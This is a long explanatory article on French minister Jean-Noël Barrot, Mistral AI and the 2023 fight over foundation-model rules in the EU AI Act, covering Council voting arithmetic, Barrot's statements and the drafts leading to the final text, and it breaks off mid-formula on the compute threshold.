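# Jean-Noël Barrot, Mistral and the push for self-regulation in the EU AI Act talks

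## Background: the AI Act talks, Mistral and Barrot's post

The Artificial Intelligence Act, or AI Act, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, and it entered into force on 1 August 2024. One of the most disputed issues near the end of the negotiations, in autumn 2023, was how to regulate foundation models, which are large AI models trained on broad data that can serve many uses, such as the ones behind ChatGPT. The European Parliament wanted binding duties for their developers, while France, Germany and Italy proposed codes of conduct instead. Jean-Noël Barrot, then France's digital minister, publicly argued for codes of conduct. Mistral AI, a Paris start-up then only a few months old, was among the European companies that could have faced the new duties.

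### How an EU law is made

Most EU laws pass through the ordinary legislative procedure. The Commission, the EU's executive arm, drafts a proposal. The elected Parliament and the Council, which consists of ministers from the 27 national governments, must then agree on a single text before it becomes law. According to the Council of the EU's *The ordinary legislative procedure*, national experts handle technical questions within the Council. Politically sensitive questions go to Coreper, the committee of the member states' ambassadors to the EU. The governments may also agree on a common position, called the "general approach", before the Parliament has finished its own, as they did for the AI Act in December 2022.

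The two sides bargain in trilogues, closed meetings of negotiators from the Parliament, the Council and the Commission. The EU treaties do not mention trilogues, which grew out of informal practice in the 1990s. *Understanding trilogue* (Del Monte, 2025) counts 973 of them in the 2019–2024 parliamentary term. The Parliament sends its rapporteurs, the members in charge of the file, who for the AI Act were Brando Benifei and Dragoș Tudorache. The country that holds the rotating six-month presidency leads the talks for the Council, and in the second half of 2023 that was Spain. French and German ministers therefore did not negotiate with the Parliament directly. Their governments had to try to influence the Spanish presidency, which could offer the Parliament only what it thought enough governments would later accept.

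The negotiators work from a table with four columns, one for each institution's position and one for the compromise wording, which changes from meeting to meeting. Little of this becomes public during the talks. Del Monte cites an EU court ruling that remarked on the absence of detailed and uniform minutes. This makes it hard to know who influenced whom in the AI Act talks, because the evidence consists largely of leaked papers, press reports and what the participants chose to say.

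A trilogue deal is also only provisional. Lawyers and officials still have to finish the text, and then the Parliament and the Council each have to approve it. Members of the Parliament can table amendments at that stage, but any change would send the text back to the Council, so they tend to accept or reject the deal as it stands. A government unhappy with the deal can also withhold its support while the final wording is being prepared, as France did between December 2023 and February 2024.

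### The blocking-minority arithmetic

The Council adopts most laws, including the AI Act, by qualified majority. According to the Council of the EU's *Qualified majority*, a law passes if at least 55% of the member states (15 of 27) vote in favour and those states hold at least 65% of the EU's population. Thirteen governments can therefore block a law by refusing to support it, whatever their population. A smaller group can also block it if its members hold more than 35% of the EU's population, but the group must include at least four states.

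The Council of the EU's *Council Decision (EU, Euratom) 2022/2518* (2022) gives the official population shares for 2023 as 18.59% for Germany, 15.16% for France and 13.32% for Italy, a total of 47.07%. The other 24 states had about 237 million inhabitants, and a qualified majority needed about 291 million. France, Germany and Italy therefore had more than enough population to block the Act, but they were one short of the four states required, and even a state as small as Malta could have been the fourth.

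The final votes took place in 2024, when new figures applied. The Council of the EU's *Council Decision (EU, Euratom) 2023/2827* (2023) changed the three countries' total only slightly, to 47.08%, so the result is the same. The table applies the rule to several possible groups, using the 2023 shares.

| Governments that vote against or abstain | States | Share of EU population | Enough to block? |
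|---|---|---|---|
| France | 1 | 15.16% | No |
| France, Germany | 2 | 33.75% | No |
| France, Germany, Italy | 3 | 47.07% | No, one state short |
| France, Germany, Italy, Malta | 4 | 47.19% | Yes |
| France, Italy, Luxembourg, Malta | 4 | 28.74% | No, too few people |

France depended heavily on Germany. With German support, France and Italy needed only one more government, of any size. Without it, they had 28.48% of the EU's population and needed at least two more states with over 6.5% between them, such as Poland and one other, or Romania and the Netherlands. Spain would also have been large enough, but it held the presidency and had written the compromise that France disliked.

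A group one vote short of a veto still has considerable leverage. An abstention counts as a vote against, so a fourth government could have helped block the Act without openly opposing it. The Council also tries to reach positions that all its members can accept, and a presidency takes a political risk when it pushes a text past three founding members of the Union, even if it has enough votes. A long delay could also have carried the negotiations past the end of the Parliament's term in 2024.

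The effect was visible well before any vote. A deal had looked close after a trilogue on 24 October 2023. According to Tech Policy Press, negotiators seemed to be heading for a tiered approach, with stricter duties mainly for the most powerful models. Three weeks later, *'AI Act', co-legislators attempt to reach agreement on foundation models*, by the Brussels news service Agence Europe, reported that several member states, including France and Germany, opposed this approach. "Several" suggests that a fourth vote against was plausible. A further meeting on 27 November ended without progress on foundation models. Agence Europe's *'AI Act', European co-legislators still looking for solutions to break deadlock* attributed the blockage to opposition from France, Germany and Italy.

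On 2 February 2024 the ambassadors in Coreper unanimously approved the final text of the AI Act, although Kroet reported in *EU countries approve technical details of AI Act* that the outcome had been uncertain until the very end.

### From rules for uses to rules for models

The Commission built its 2021 proposal around the uses of AI. *Artificial intelligence act* (Madiega, 2024) explains that the proposal sorted AI systems into four levels of risk. The proposal would have banned a few practices, such as social scoring by public authorities. High-risk systems, such as those used in medical devices or law enforcement, would have had to meet requirements on data, testing, human oversight and cybersecurity before they could be sold. Chatbots and deepfakes would have been subject to transparency rules, and other systems would have faced no new obligations. Codes of conduct had a minor role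 in the draft from the start. The Commission hoped they would encourage developers outside the high-risk category to follow the high-risk requirements voluntarily.

Under such a scheme, a company's duties depend on what its system is for, so a model with many uses has no obvious place in it. *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024) makes this point about systems like ChatGPT. The 2021 proposal had no provisions for foundation models.

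The Commission's proposal did not use the term "foundation model", which researchers at Stanford University coined four months later, in August 2021. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Hudson et al., 2021) applied it to any model that developers train on broad data and can then adapt to a wide range of tasks. The training mostly needs no human labels, because a language model can learn by predicting missing words in ordinary text, which is abundant. A company can then fine-tune the model, adjusting it with a smaller set of examples, to answer customers' questions or summarise contracts. The Stanford group chose the word "foundation" because such a model is unfinished by itself and many products are built on it.

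Both sides of the later dispute could have found support in that paper. Defects in a foundation model pass to all the products built on it, which is a reason to place duties on the model's maker. But there is also a reason to keep regulating uses, since Bommasani and colleagues observed that the social effects of a specific system with specific users are easier to reason about than those of a model with countless unforeseen applications.

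OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and by January 2023 it had an estimated 100 million monthly users. The timing was awkward for the Council, whose general approach dates from 25 November, five days before the release (Radel-Cormann, 2024, *EU Institutions reached agreement on AI Act*). The document did contain some provisions on AI that can serve many purposes.

The Parliament was still working on its position and could react. On 14 June 2023 it adopted a text by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, as Mondaq recorded. That text introduced the term "foundation model" into the draft law. Its definition, which the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2023) reproduced in a client note, is close to the Stanford one: broad training data, general output, and adaptability to many distinct tasks. The Parliament placed duties on the developers of such models regardless of the risk category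 of the eventual use. In the final Act, the negotiators replaced the term with "general-purpose AI models" (GPAI models), so the debate of 2023 and the law of 2024 use different names for much the same thing.

### Mistral

Three French researchers founded Mistral AI in 2023. Arthur Mensch, the chief executive, came from Google's DeepMind, and Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix came from Meta. Mistral AI dates its founding to April, while École Polytechnique's *Mistral AI, the French AI nugget co-founded by two X alumni* (2023) gives February. The company hired its first employee on 5 June. On 13 June it closed its seed round, a start-up's first funding, raising a record €105 million. It had no product at the time, as Taylor (2023) pointed out in *A.I. company raises record $113 million just a month after being founded*. Its first model, Mistral 7B, followed on 27 September. The model was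 small, with about seven billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), and anyone could download it and build on it for free. In December the American venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz led a round that raised another €385 million, according to *Shaping the Artificial Intelligence Revolution* (2023), a notice from Orrick, the law firm that advised Mistral.

The June round closed one day before the Parliament's vote, and Mistral dates its December round to three days after the provisional deal on the Act. The timing suggests that investors were negotiating the larger December round while the rules for Mistral's main product were still undecided, and that the uncertainty did not deter them. The timing is not evidence of influence.

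### Barrot and the other French voices

Barrot, born in 1983, is an economist who taught at the business school HEC Paris before he entered the National Assembly in 2017. He belongs to the Democratic Movement, a centrist party allied with President Emmanuel Macron. On 4 July 2022 he became minister delegate for the digital transition and telecommunications, succeeding Cédric O, who later took a role at Mistral. A minister delegate runs a defined portfolio under a full minister. Barrot served under Bruno Le Maire at the economy and finance ministry, known as Bercy after its district of Paris.

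He remained digital minister until 11 January 2024, when Gabriel Attal's government replaced Élisabeth Borne's. He returned to government on 8 February 2024 as minister delegate for European affairs, and has been minister for Europe and foreign affairs since 21 September 2024. He was therefore digital minister throughout the dispute over foundation models in the AI Act and on the night of the provisional deal, but he held no government office on 2 February 2024, when France finally gave its approval in Coreper.

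Barrot was also not the only one who spoke for France. Le Maire outranked him and had digital sovereignty in his own title. Macron spoke on AI too, and a French president whose own camp is in government has the last word on a matter this important. In Brussels, the French ambassador took part in Coreper. Barrot's public statements are therefore good evidence of the government's position on a given day, but much weaker evidence of who in Paris had set it.

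### Timeline, June 2023 to August 2024

The dates of the formal steps come mainly from Madiega and the European Parliament's *Artificial intelligence act*, and the hours of the last trilogue from Agence Europe.

- **13 June 2023:** Mistral closes its €105 million seed round.
- **14 June 2023:** The Parliament adopts its position, with rules for foundation models; trilogues begin the same month.
- **27 September 2023:** Mistral releases its first model, Mistral 7B.
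- **24 October 2023:** Negotiators make progress on foundation models at a trilogue but reach no agreement.
- **14 November 2023:** A technical meeting takes up foundation models, with France, Germany and other states now opposed to the Spanish presidency's tiered approach.
- **18 November 2023:** France, Germany and Italy circulate their joint paper in favour of codes of conduct.
- **27 November 2023:** Another technical meeting ends in deadlock over foundation models.
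- **6 December 2023:** The final trilogue opens at 3 p.m.
- **7 December 2023:** The negotiators break off at 1 p.m., after 22 hours, with foundation models settled.
- **8 December 2023:** The Parliament and the Council reach a provisional deal late in the evening; some official accounts give 9 December.
- **11 December 2023:** Mistral announces its €385 million funding round.
- **11 January 2024:** Barrot leaves the digital post.
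- **26 January 2024:** The Council circulates the final compromise text to the governments.
- **2 February 2024:** Coreper approves the text unanimously.
- **8 February 2024:** Barrot becomes minister delegate for European affairs.
- **13 March 2024:** The Parliament adopts the Act by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions.
- **21 May 2024:** The Council adopts the Act.
- **13 June 2024:** The Parliament and the Council sign it.
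- **12 July 2024:** The EU publishes it in the Official Journal.
- **1 August 2024:** The Act enters into force.

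## What Barrot said in public, and the case he made

Barrot's emphasis shifted during 2023. In April and May he praised the draft Act and asked lawmakers to strengthen it. From June he criticised the Parliament's version as a threat to European developers. The fewest direct quotations from him date from October and November, when the dispute over foundation models was most intense.

### Spring 2023: praise for the draft

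Barrot set out his starting position in the National Assembly, in an answer that the official journal published on 5 April 2023. He said France had to master AI instead of merely being subjected to it. Hervé Saulignac, the Socialist deputy who had asked the question, then revealed that ChatGPT had written the question, and complained that the EU's legislative process was too slow. According to the Assemblée nationale's *Intelligence artificielle*, Barrot replied that Europe would soon be the first democracy with a framework for AI. He described the framework purely in terms of uses, saying it would ban some, require transparency declarations and audits for others, and authorise the rest.

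On 17 April Barrot spoke at a debate club of the business newspaper Les Echos. Wavestone, the consultancy that co-organised the event, summarised his remarks in *Quelle politique nationale en matière de souveraineté numérique ?* (2023). He said it was indispensable for France and Europe to have their own models, partly because a system like ChatGPT reflects its designers' view of the world. Start-up and investor associations already feared that tougher rules would slow them down. Barrot answered that regulation and innovation "sont compatibles" (are compatible), in the summary's words. His examples included regulatory sandboxes, which let companies test a product for a limited time without the usual rules, and the EU's rules on crypto-assets.

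He went further on 9 May, before the Assembly's committee on culture and education. He wanted lawmakers to "renforcer" (strengthen) the draft Act to deal with the new questions that ChatGPT and similar tools had raised about copyright, privacy and disinformation. But he rejected the approach of the Italian data protection authority, which had blocked ChatGPT. He found a reading of EU data protection law strict enough to stop AI development in Europe "insensée" (senseless), according to the Assemblée nationale's *Audition de M. Jean-Noël Barrot* (2023). His turn in June looks less like a change of mind because he already favoured protecting the people whom AI affects but opposed rules that might stop Europeans from building models.

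### June 2023: an "ardent obligation"

Barrot's best-known phrase comes from another answer in the Assembly, published on 7 June, a week before the European Parliament voted on its position. He said France had an "ardente obligation" (ardent obligation) to ensure that generative AI models were developed in France and Europe in the coming months. He ruled out leaving the technology in the hands of "puissants intérêts privés" (powerful private interests) on which Europe would come to depend. He mentioned regulation only in one sentence at the end, promising to seek a "juste équilibre" (fair balance) between protecting citizens and encouraging innovation. Jean-François Portarrieu, the deputy who asked the question, had said it was becoming hard to settle for recommendations and lists of good practices. The Assemblée nationale's *Intelligence artificielle* contains no reply from Barrot on that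 point, which became the main objection to codes of conduct five months later.

Around the same time, he told Politico that the Parliament's position was "excessive" and could prevent European companies from developing systems like ChatGPT. AI Business' *France* quotes him as saying that Europe had a "pressing obligation" to develop generative models within months, to avoid relying on foreign ones for years or decades. He used nearly the same phrase in his Assembly answer, so it was probably a prepared line.

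In the Politico interview he also complained that the draft did not cover intellectual property, disinformation or privacy. He was therefore objecting that the text both demanded too much and covered too little. These complaints are compatible if the draft placed too many duties on model developers and gave everyone else too little protection. But France did not keep complaining about the gaps for long. By early 2024 it considered the Act's clause on copyright transparency too broad, according to Open Future's *Compromise text approved by the Member States* (2024).

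### October to December 2023

Barrot's public role in October and early November was partly diplomatic. He and Le Maire represented France at the first AI Safety Summit, held in Britain on 1 and 2 November, according to an Assemblée nationale document. Piquard (2023), in *De Bruxelles à Londres, des voies concurrentes pour réguler l'IA*, reported before the summit that Barrot was among the leaders who considered its focus on extreme risks complementary to the AI Act, though the article does not quote him.

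The joint paper of 18 November came from three governments, and no quotation from those weeks has been found in which Barrot himself defends the codes. His reasons therefore have to be drawn from what he said before and afterwards.

Barrot spoke to reporters again on 5 December, the eve of the final trilogue. He said that the two sides were moving closer but were still apart, and that he did not want to rush to meet a date. There were, he said, "too many significant points to cover in one night". Reuters' *More talks required on AI rules even if there is a deal* (2023) reports that he singled out biometric surveillance and general-purpose AI. He was right that one night would not be enough, since the talks took about 37 hours, but the negotiators did not need another trilogue.

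### His reaction to the deal

Thierry Breton, the French commissioner responsible for the Act, greeted the agreement of 8 December with "Historic!" and called it a launchpad for European start-ups (*The European AI Act is here!*, 2023). According to *Will the AI Act help or hinder Europe's catch-up?* (2023), an interview that the French think tank IRIS published ten days after the deal, Barrot said the agreement would preserve Europe's ability to develop its own AI and maintain its strategic autonomy. But this is the interviewer's paraphrase, in the preamble to a question, and Barrot's original wording has not been established.

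The paraphrase makes Barrot sound satisfied, but he was more likely setting the preservation of European AI as a condition the text still had to meet. France promised to scrutinise the text and withheld its approval for eight weeks, which a government already satisfied with it would be unlikely to do. Someone summarising the interview could easily have changed a sentence such as "we will make sure that the text preserves" to "the text will preserve". Until the original turns up, the IRIS interview is weak evidence that Barrot endorsed the deal.

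### What he said later

Barrot gave his fullest account of the French position in January 2025, when he was foreign minister. Ugo Bernalicis, a deputy of the left-wing party La France insoumise, had asked about a report by the investigative outlet Disclose. According to Bernalicis, the report described how France had secretly pressed in 2023 for exceptions that would allow real-time biometric recognition in public places. Barrot replied that France had opposed some provisions of the Act because they endangered the ability of France and Europe to have their own tools and would have left them dependent on American and Chinese ones. He said France had opposed others because they intruded on national security, which he regarded as a matter for the member states.

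These two reasons match the two subjects he had named on 5 December 2023. The match supports his account, although he gave it in answer to an accusation and more than a year later. Foundation models were therefore only part of what France wanted from the talks. His most general statement of the case, also in the Assemblée nationale's *Directive européenne sur l'intelligence artificielle*, is that whoever designs the tools always has more influence over their use than whoever regulates them.

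Less than two weeks later, at the AI Action Summit in Paris, Barrot said that the Digital Markets Act, the EU's law against unfair practices by the largest platforms, might not be enough to keep AI markets competitive. Hersey (2025) reported in *Open source, not DMA, is needed for AI competition issues* that Barrot saw open-source technology as a possible answer. In April 2023 he had cited the same law as proof that regulation could help innovative companies.

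### Who named Mistral

There is no known direct quotation in which Barrot gives Mistral, or national champions in general, as a reason for lighter rules. This means little for the spring, when Mistral barely existed, but is more notable for 5 December, when the company was at the centre of the press coverage.

Two statements come close. The Irish Times' *Will regulation help or hinder AI innovation in Europe?* (2023) mentions that Barrot warmly congratulated Mistral on its seed round, in which the French public investment bank Bpifrance took part. His congratulations did not refer to the Act. Wavestone's summary of the April debate ends with a remark about the competitiveness of French "champions" on the European market, but Barrot was presenting EU rules as a help to them.

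Others linked France's position to Mistral. Verfassungsblog's *BigTech's Efforts to Derail the AI Act* (2023), by Jascha Bareis, attributed the position of the three governments to pressure from Mistral and its German counterpart Aleph Alpha. DataEthics' *How the EU became world champion in democratic regulation of artificial intelligence* went further and said Mistral led Macron to oppose parts of the draft. In February 2024, Agence Europe's *AI Act, Member States give green light to political agreement* attributed the French and German requests for looser rules to a wish to protect "their respective national champions". The explanation is plausible, because there were few other French companies Barrot could have meant when he spoke of European models. But it comes from observers, and Barrot himself spoke of Europe's autonomy.

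### Dependence on foreign models

Taken together, Barrot's statements form an argument in three steps. First, Europe needs its own foundation models to avoid depending on foreign ones. Second, heavy duties on developers would stop young European companies from building them. Third, the danger comes from how people use AI, so the law should regulate uses and leave the models largely alone. Barrot stated the first step often and the second more briefly. On the third, he described the draft Act as a law about uses, and the joint paper used that description to argue for exempting models from binding rules.

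Later events gave the first step some support. In June 2026 the French deputy Xavier Albertini told the Assembly that the American government had just forced Anthropic, a leading American developer, to reserve its most advanced models for US nationals, and that tools used across Europe had stopped working overnight. The economy minister, Roland Lescure, expected Washington to revise the decision within days but saw it as a reason to invest more in French and European AI. According to the Assemblée nationale's *Intelligence artificielle française et européenne*, he wanted a middle way between no regulation and ill-considered regulation, and he did not conclude that Europe should regulate less.

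Critics in 2023 accepted the worry about dependence but used it to argue against the French position. Bengio, Chatila and Miailhe (2023), writing in Le Monde with eleven other specialists, warned in *Renoncer à un encadrement juridique ambitieux de l'intelligence artificielle* that without binding duties, European manufacturers and small businesses would become dependent on the most powerful model providers. An exemption would also cover American developers, who had the most models to sell. They argued that compliance would serve as a label of trust for the new European developers and give them a competitive advantage. The Irish Times had made a similar suggestion in July, noting that Mistral said it intended to comply fully with the Act.

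Barrot's side could answer that a label helps only companies that survive long enough to earn it. The disagreement would then be about how large the burden is, and his quoted remarks contain no figures on that.

### The cost for young companies

The argument about cost depends on the burdens being fixed rather than proportional to a company's size. A company has to write technical documentation and test its model however many customers it has. If these duties cost €1 million a year, to take an illustrative figure, that would be almost 1% of the €105 million that Mistral raised in its seed round, but only 0.001% of the revenue of a company that takes in €100 billion a year. Rémi Bourgeot, an economist interviewed by IRIS, made the point more explicitly than Barrot did. He said that complex rules could crush European start-ups while the American giants, which were far ahead, found them easier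 to manage.

One good reply is to vary the duties with the size of the developer or the reach of the model. Open Future, which advocates open-source development, published such a proposal with several partners in July 2023 and describes it in *The EU should not trust AI companies to self-regulate* (2023). All foundation models would have had to meet basic transparency and documentation requirements, which well-run open-source projects largely meet anyway. Stricter duties would have applied only to models that better-resourced commercial developers deployed at scale. The Spanish presidency's tiered compromise of November had much in common with this proposal, and the Parliament's negotiators were also willing to exempt research and prototypes before they reached the market.

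Tiering resolves most of the objection about cost if the threshold for the stricter duties is set in the right place. A European company that grows fast enough to compete with the American leaders will eventually cross it. France later objected that the threshold was too low. That objection concerns where to set the threshold and does not justify removing binding duties from every model.

The other reply is that exempting the developer shifts the costs to those who use its model. Bengio and colleagues warned that if the law regulates only the companies that build on a foundation model, those companies alone have to answer for defects they did not cause. They often cannot find the defects either, because they see what the model produces but usually not its training data or the tests behind it. Bareis made the same point in Verfassungsblog and wrote that those paying would include thousands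 of downstream users, public agencies and small businesses. A thousand companies that each test the same model for the same flaw spend far more than one developer who tests it once, and they probably test it less well.

Open Future doubted that the market would produce enough disclosure, though a defender of the French position could say that customers are free to refuse a model whose maker discloses too little. Open Future cited a paper by a former OpenAI board member and others that described investment in more interpretable models as a "reducible" cost, and concluded that even the richest companies avoid such spending unless the law requires it. The point about shifted costs seems the most damaging to Barrot's case, because most young European companies using AI were going to build on somebody else's model.

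### Regulating uses or regulating models

The joint paper stated the third step as a principle. According to the summary in Digital Watch's *Germany, France, and Italy reach consensus on AI Act with mandatory self-regulation*, the Act regulates the application of AI rather than the technology, because the risks lie in the application. The Commission's 2021 proposal had followed the same logic, and Barrot had described the draft in these terms in April and May.

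Arthur Mensch of Mistral made the argument most sharply in a November 2023 statement, which the programmer Willison (2023) reproduced on his blog. Mensch compared a foundation model to an engine without a use. He wrote that nobody regulates the C programming language even though criminals can write malware in it. Governments instead ban the malware and strengthen the networks, and he saw nothing in the behaviour of language models that called for a different approach.

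The comparison has some force, because nobody can test a model in advance for every possible use, and a hospital or a bank knows its own setting better than the developer does. But C's rules are written down, and a programmer can check what an instruction will do. A foundation model learns its behaviour from data, and Bengio and colleagues pointed out that even its designers do not understand precisely how it works. A flaw in it can pass into every product built on it, as Bommasani and colleagues observed in 2021. The engine is not a good example either, since European aviation authorities certify aircraft engines separately from the aircraft.

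Critics also argued that the largest models bring risks of their own. Bengio and colleagues expected waves of disinformation, fraud and cybersecurity accidents. A rule about high-risk uses does little to stop someone from committing fraud with a general model, because that person will not register the use or carry out an audit. The Parliament's negotiators therefore wanted developers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them internally, run adversarial tests in which experts try to make a model misbehave, and protect the models against attack.

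Barrot's presence at the British summit does not fit easily with a strict version of the principle. The organisers wanted to discuss the most powerful models, their deliberate misuse and the chance that humans might lose control of them. If he considered that work complementary to the Act, he presumably accepted that some risks come from the model itself. He could still have held that governments should handle those risks through international cooperation rather than through a law on products. That position would be coherent, but narrower than the joint paper's.

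### Codes without sanctions

Someone can accept all three steps and still doubt the remedy. The joint paper called it "mandatory self-regulation", and the news site Euractiv (2023) reported that the codes of conduct would at first have carried no sanctions. Open Future called the phrase an oxymoron, and Bareis asked how a rule could be mandatory when nobody enforces it. The rapporteur Dragoș Tudorache had told Piquard in October that experience with social networks had shown voluntary commitments were not enough.

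The defence of codes of conduct is that they are quicker to write and change than a law. That matters for a technology that had changed so much since the Commission's proposal, and governments could add sanctions if developers ignored the codes. The idea was not unusual, since the G7 countries were discussing a code of conduct that autumn and American companies had accepted voluntary commitments in Washington. But sanctions that may come later are a weak incentive for a company racing its competitors now. The need for speed is also a reason to leave technical details out of the law, but the law can still make the basic duties binding.

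### Barrot and the government's line

Macron used harsher language than Barrot. In October, according to Piquard, he was among those warning that the Act could become a straitjacket for innovation. On 11 December, three days after the deal, he said in Toulouse that the rules were "not a good idea". He said Europe was far behind the Americans and the Chinese and risked regulating "things that we no longer produce or invent". If it lost leaders or pioneers as a result, he added, it would have to revisit the text. Brussels Signal's *EU's AI regulation framework 'not a good idea', Macron says* reports that French media also took his remarks as an attack on Breton, with whom he had quarrelled before, so the Act may not have been the only reason for his harsh tone.

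Barrot was as blunt in June, when he used the word "excessive", but in December he seemed to be still bargaining. The remarks about French language and culture, and his early insistence on payment for authors, also seem more his own. The central claim predated both his time in office and Mistral. In February 2022, five months before Barrot took office, his predecessor Cédric O presented France's digital priorities for its Council presidency to a European Parliament committee. Agence Europe's *AI, French Presidency of EU Council wants to avoid risk* reported that France wanted to keep the rules from crowding out systems developed by European companies. Mistral may have given the French government a stronger reason to hold this view, but it cannot have been its origin.

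Public statements are good evidence of what France asked for, when it asked, and which reasons it was willing to give, but much weaker evidence of influence. Barrot's remark on 5 December that another trilogue would be fine may have been an honest forecast, or it may have been a way to press the Spanish presidency by showing that France could wait. His wording doesn't show which it was, or what French officials were telling the presidency in private.

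## The negotiating documents and the final law

The drafts the negotiators exchanged are a more direct test of French influence than ministers' statements, because each one records what an institution or government would accept on a given date. The table shows what six successive texts required of model makers. Several set stricter rules for models with "systemic risk", which the European Commission explains as a risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced models.

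| Text | Duties for all models | Extra duties for the most powerful models | Codes and sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parliament's position, June 2023 | Risk reduction, data checks, testing, documentation, quality management, registration | None, since the full list applied to every model | Binding rules with fines |
| Spanish presidency's drafts, October and November 2023 | Technical documentation, proof of copyright compliance | Registration, systemic-risk assessment, audits, adversarial testing | Binding rules that the Commission enforces |
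| Joint paper, 18 November 2023 | Model cards | None | Code of conduct in place of rules; sanctions only after repeated breaches |
| Commission's compromise, 19 November 2023 | Model cards | Additional monitoring | Codes of practice as guidance; no mention of sanctions |
| Provisional deal, December 2023 | Technical documentation, copyright compliance, summary of training content | Evaluation, adversarial testing, risk mitigation, incident reports, cybersecurity, energy reports | Binding rules with fines; codes help developers comply |
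| Published Act, July 2024 | As in the deal, plus information for companies that build on the model | Largely as in the deal, plus notification to the Commission | Binding rules with fines; codes help developers comply |

### Before the joint paper

The Parliament's position, later published in the Official Journal (European Parliament, 2024), put seven duties on every developer of a foundation model. Before release, a developer would have had to reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law. It would also have had to check its training data for bias, run a quality management system and register the model in an EU database. Makers of generative models would also have had to guard against illegal output and publish a summary of the copyrighted material in their training data. All these duties applied to open-source models too,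 so the Parliament's position was the harshest of the six texts for Mistral.

The negotiators had largely given up on uniform rules before the joint paper was written. At the trilogue of 2 and 3 October, the Commission suggested good practices for all models and heavier duties for some, according to Open Future's *Commission proposes a “two tier compromise solution” for foundation models* (2023). The Spanish presidency then circulated a three-tier plan, with transparency for all models, more duties for "very capable" ones and a separate tier for general-purpose systems with many registered users. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2023) concluded that the Parliament had abandoned uniform rules by accepting tiers, and noted that the stricter duties would fall mainly on non-European companies.

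Spain's draft of 5 November put the tiers into legal language. Two days later the presidency added enforcement rules. According to Akin's *Further Progress on Clarifying Obligations on AI Foundation Models* (2023), the Commission alone would investigate developers, and it could demand access to their models and impose sanctions. The final Act kept that arrangement.

The largest cut in duties for a company like Mistral therefore came in October, before France, Germany and Italy wrote their paper. French pressure may have contributed, since Barrot had called the Parliament's text excessive in June. But the Commission and Spain had their own reason to adopt tiers, which let them regulate the leading American companies without burdening everyone else.

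### What the three governments proposed

The talks broke down on 9 November at a meeting of the Council's telecommunications working group, where several governments opposed any rules for foundation models. Taylor Wessing reported that the Parliament's representatives ended the meeting two hours early. Nine days later the three governments circulated their alternative.

France, Germany and Italy rejected "un-tested norms" for foundation models in *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* (2023). They proposed instead that each developer publish a model card, a fact sheet on what the model can do and where it fails. The card could include the number of parameters, the intended use, and the results of bias studies and security tests. Publishing it would be the only mandatory element. A governance body could help write guidelines and check the cards. Companies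 could report a developer's breaches to this body, which would make suspected violations public.

Sanctions were a distant prospect, because an observation period would come first. If developers repeatedly broke the transparency requirements and did not correct the breaches, officials would analyse the failures and assess the impact of possible remedies before a sanction system could be introduced. If that system required a new EU law, it might have taken years, as the AI Act did. A developer who accurately described a dangerous model would probably not have been sanctioned.

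The governments also opposed any two-tier approach. On 24 October, the European AI Forum's *Regulation of Foundation Models / General Purpose AI in the EU AI Act* (2023), co-signed by Germany's best-known model developer, Aleph Alpha, had accepted tiers in principle. The signatories objected to using computing power as the measure because they saw no correlation between it and risk. They proposed outside testing and independent audits for closed models, which their makers do not publish. Less than four weeks later, the German government signed a paper that asked for less regulation than Aleph Alpha had been prepared to accept.

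### The compromise and the December deal

The Commission produced its own text a day after the joint paper. It included model cards and codes, but kept the tiers and made the codes a guide to complying with the law. An anonymous Parliament official had told Euractiv that the joint paper was "a declaration of war", so a text that used the three governments' terms but kept binding duties was clearly useful as a compromise.

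France came closest to winning on 27 November, when the Spanish presidency told the Parliament that it would not go beyond codes of conduct, as Agence Europe reported. The presidency was probably conveying what it could get past the other governments, not a change in Spain's own position. Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (2023) described the Council on 1 December as still divided, with Spain in favour of two tiers.

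Ten days later the Council's negotiators accepted binding duties for all models. Agence Europe's *After more than 32 hours of discussions, Europe’s co-legislators are pulling out* described the outcome as close to the Commission's compromise, while a later Agence Europe article concluded that the Parliament's approach seemed to have prevailed. Both descriptions are fair, because the Parliament had lost a good deal since June but had defeated the joint paper's central demand.

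The published Act sets out the result in Articles 51 to 56. Article 51 defines which models carry systemic risk, and Article 52 covers notification. Article 53 sets the duties for all models, Article 54 requires non-European developers to appoint a representative in the EU, and Article 55 adds duties for systemic-risk models. Article 56 covers codes of practice. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) summarises the extra duties for systemic-risk models as notifying the Commission, evaluating the model, reducing systemic risks, reporting serious incidents and securing the model against attack.

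These articles omit two requirements from Spain's November draft. Developers of the most powerful models do not need an outside audit, since a recital (an explanatory paragraph before the articles) lets them choose between internal and external testing. They also do not have to register their models in the public database, although the Commission publishes a list of models with systemic risk. These are the clearest reductions after 18 November, and they are small compared with what the three governments had wanted.

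### Which French demands survived

The last two demands in this table date from January 2024. The others come from the joint paper.

| French demand | Published Act | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Separate models from general-purpose systems | Separate definitions | Survived |
| Model cards | Binding documentation duties | Survived in a stricter form |
| A governance body | AI Office within the Commission | Survived in a stricter form |
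| Codes of conduct in place of rules | Codes of practice that help developers follow the rules | Diluted |
| No sanctions at first | Fines start one year after the duties | Diluted |
| No tiers | Stricter tier for systemic risk | Failed |
| No binding rules for foundation models | Binding duties for all of them, with an open-source exemption | Failed |
| Looser test for systemic risk | Same threshold, which the Commission can change | Diluted |
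| Protection of business secrets | Recital on the training summary | Diluted |

A demand may match the law without having caused its wording. The demands that survived were the ones hardly anyone opposed. Spain's draft already separated models from systems, and researchers had introduced model cards in 2018. Stanford CRFM found that transparency was central to the Parliament's position, the Spanish proposal and the joint paper.

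Even a failed demand for no rules can lead other governments to settle for weaker ones, and the missing audit requirement might be an example. Measuring this effect would require knowing what the Council would have accepted without the joint paper. The best available substitute is the Spanish presidency's draft of 5 November, but the presidency knew that some governments were unhappy and may have softened the text in advance.

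### The systemic-risk threshold

Under Article 51 of the EU AI Act, a model counts as having systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities". The law presumes this when training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, which are basic additions and multiplications. The figure is the total number of operations, although some industry statements and press reports in 2023 treated it as a speed. A developer can try to rebut the presumption. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold. One criterion is the model's reach among registered business users, a remnant of Spain's third tier.

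A common approximation for the computation is

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens,

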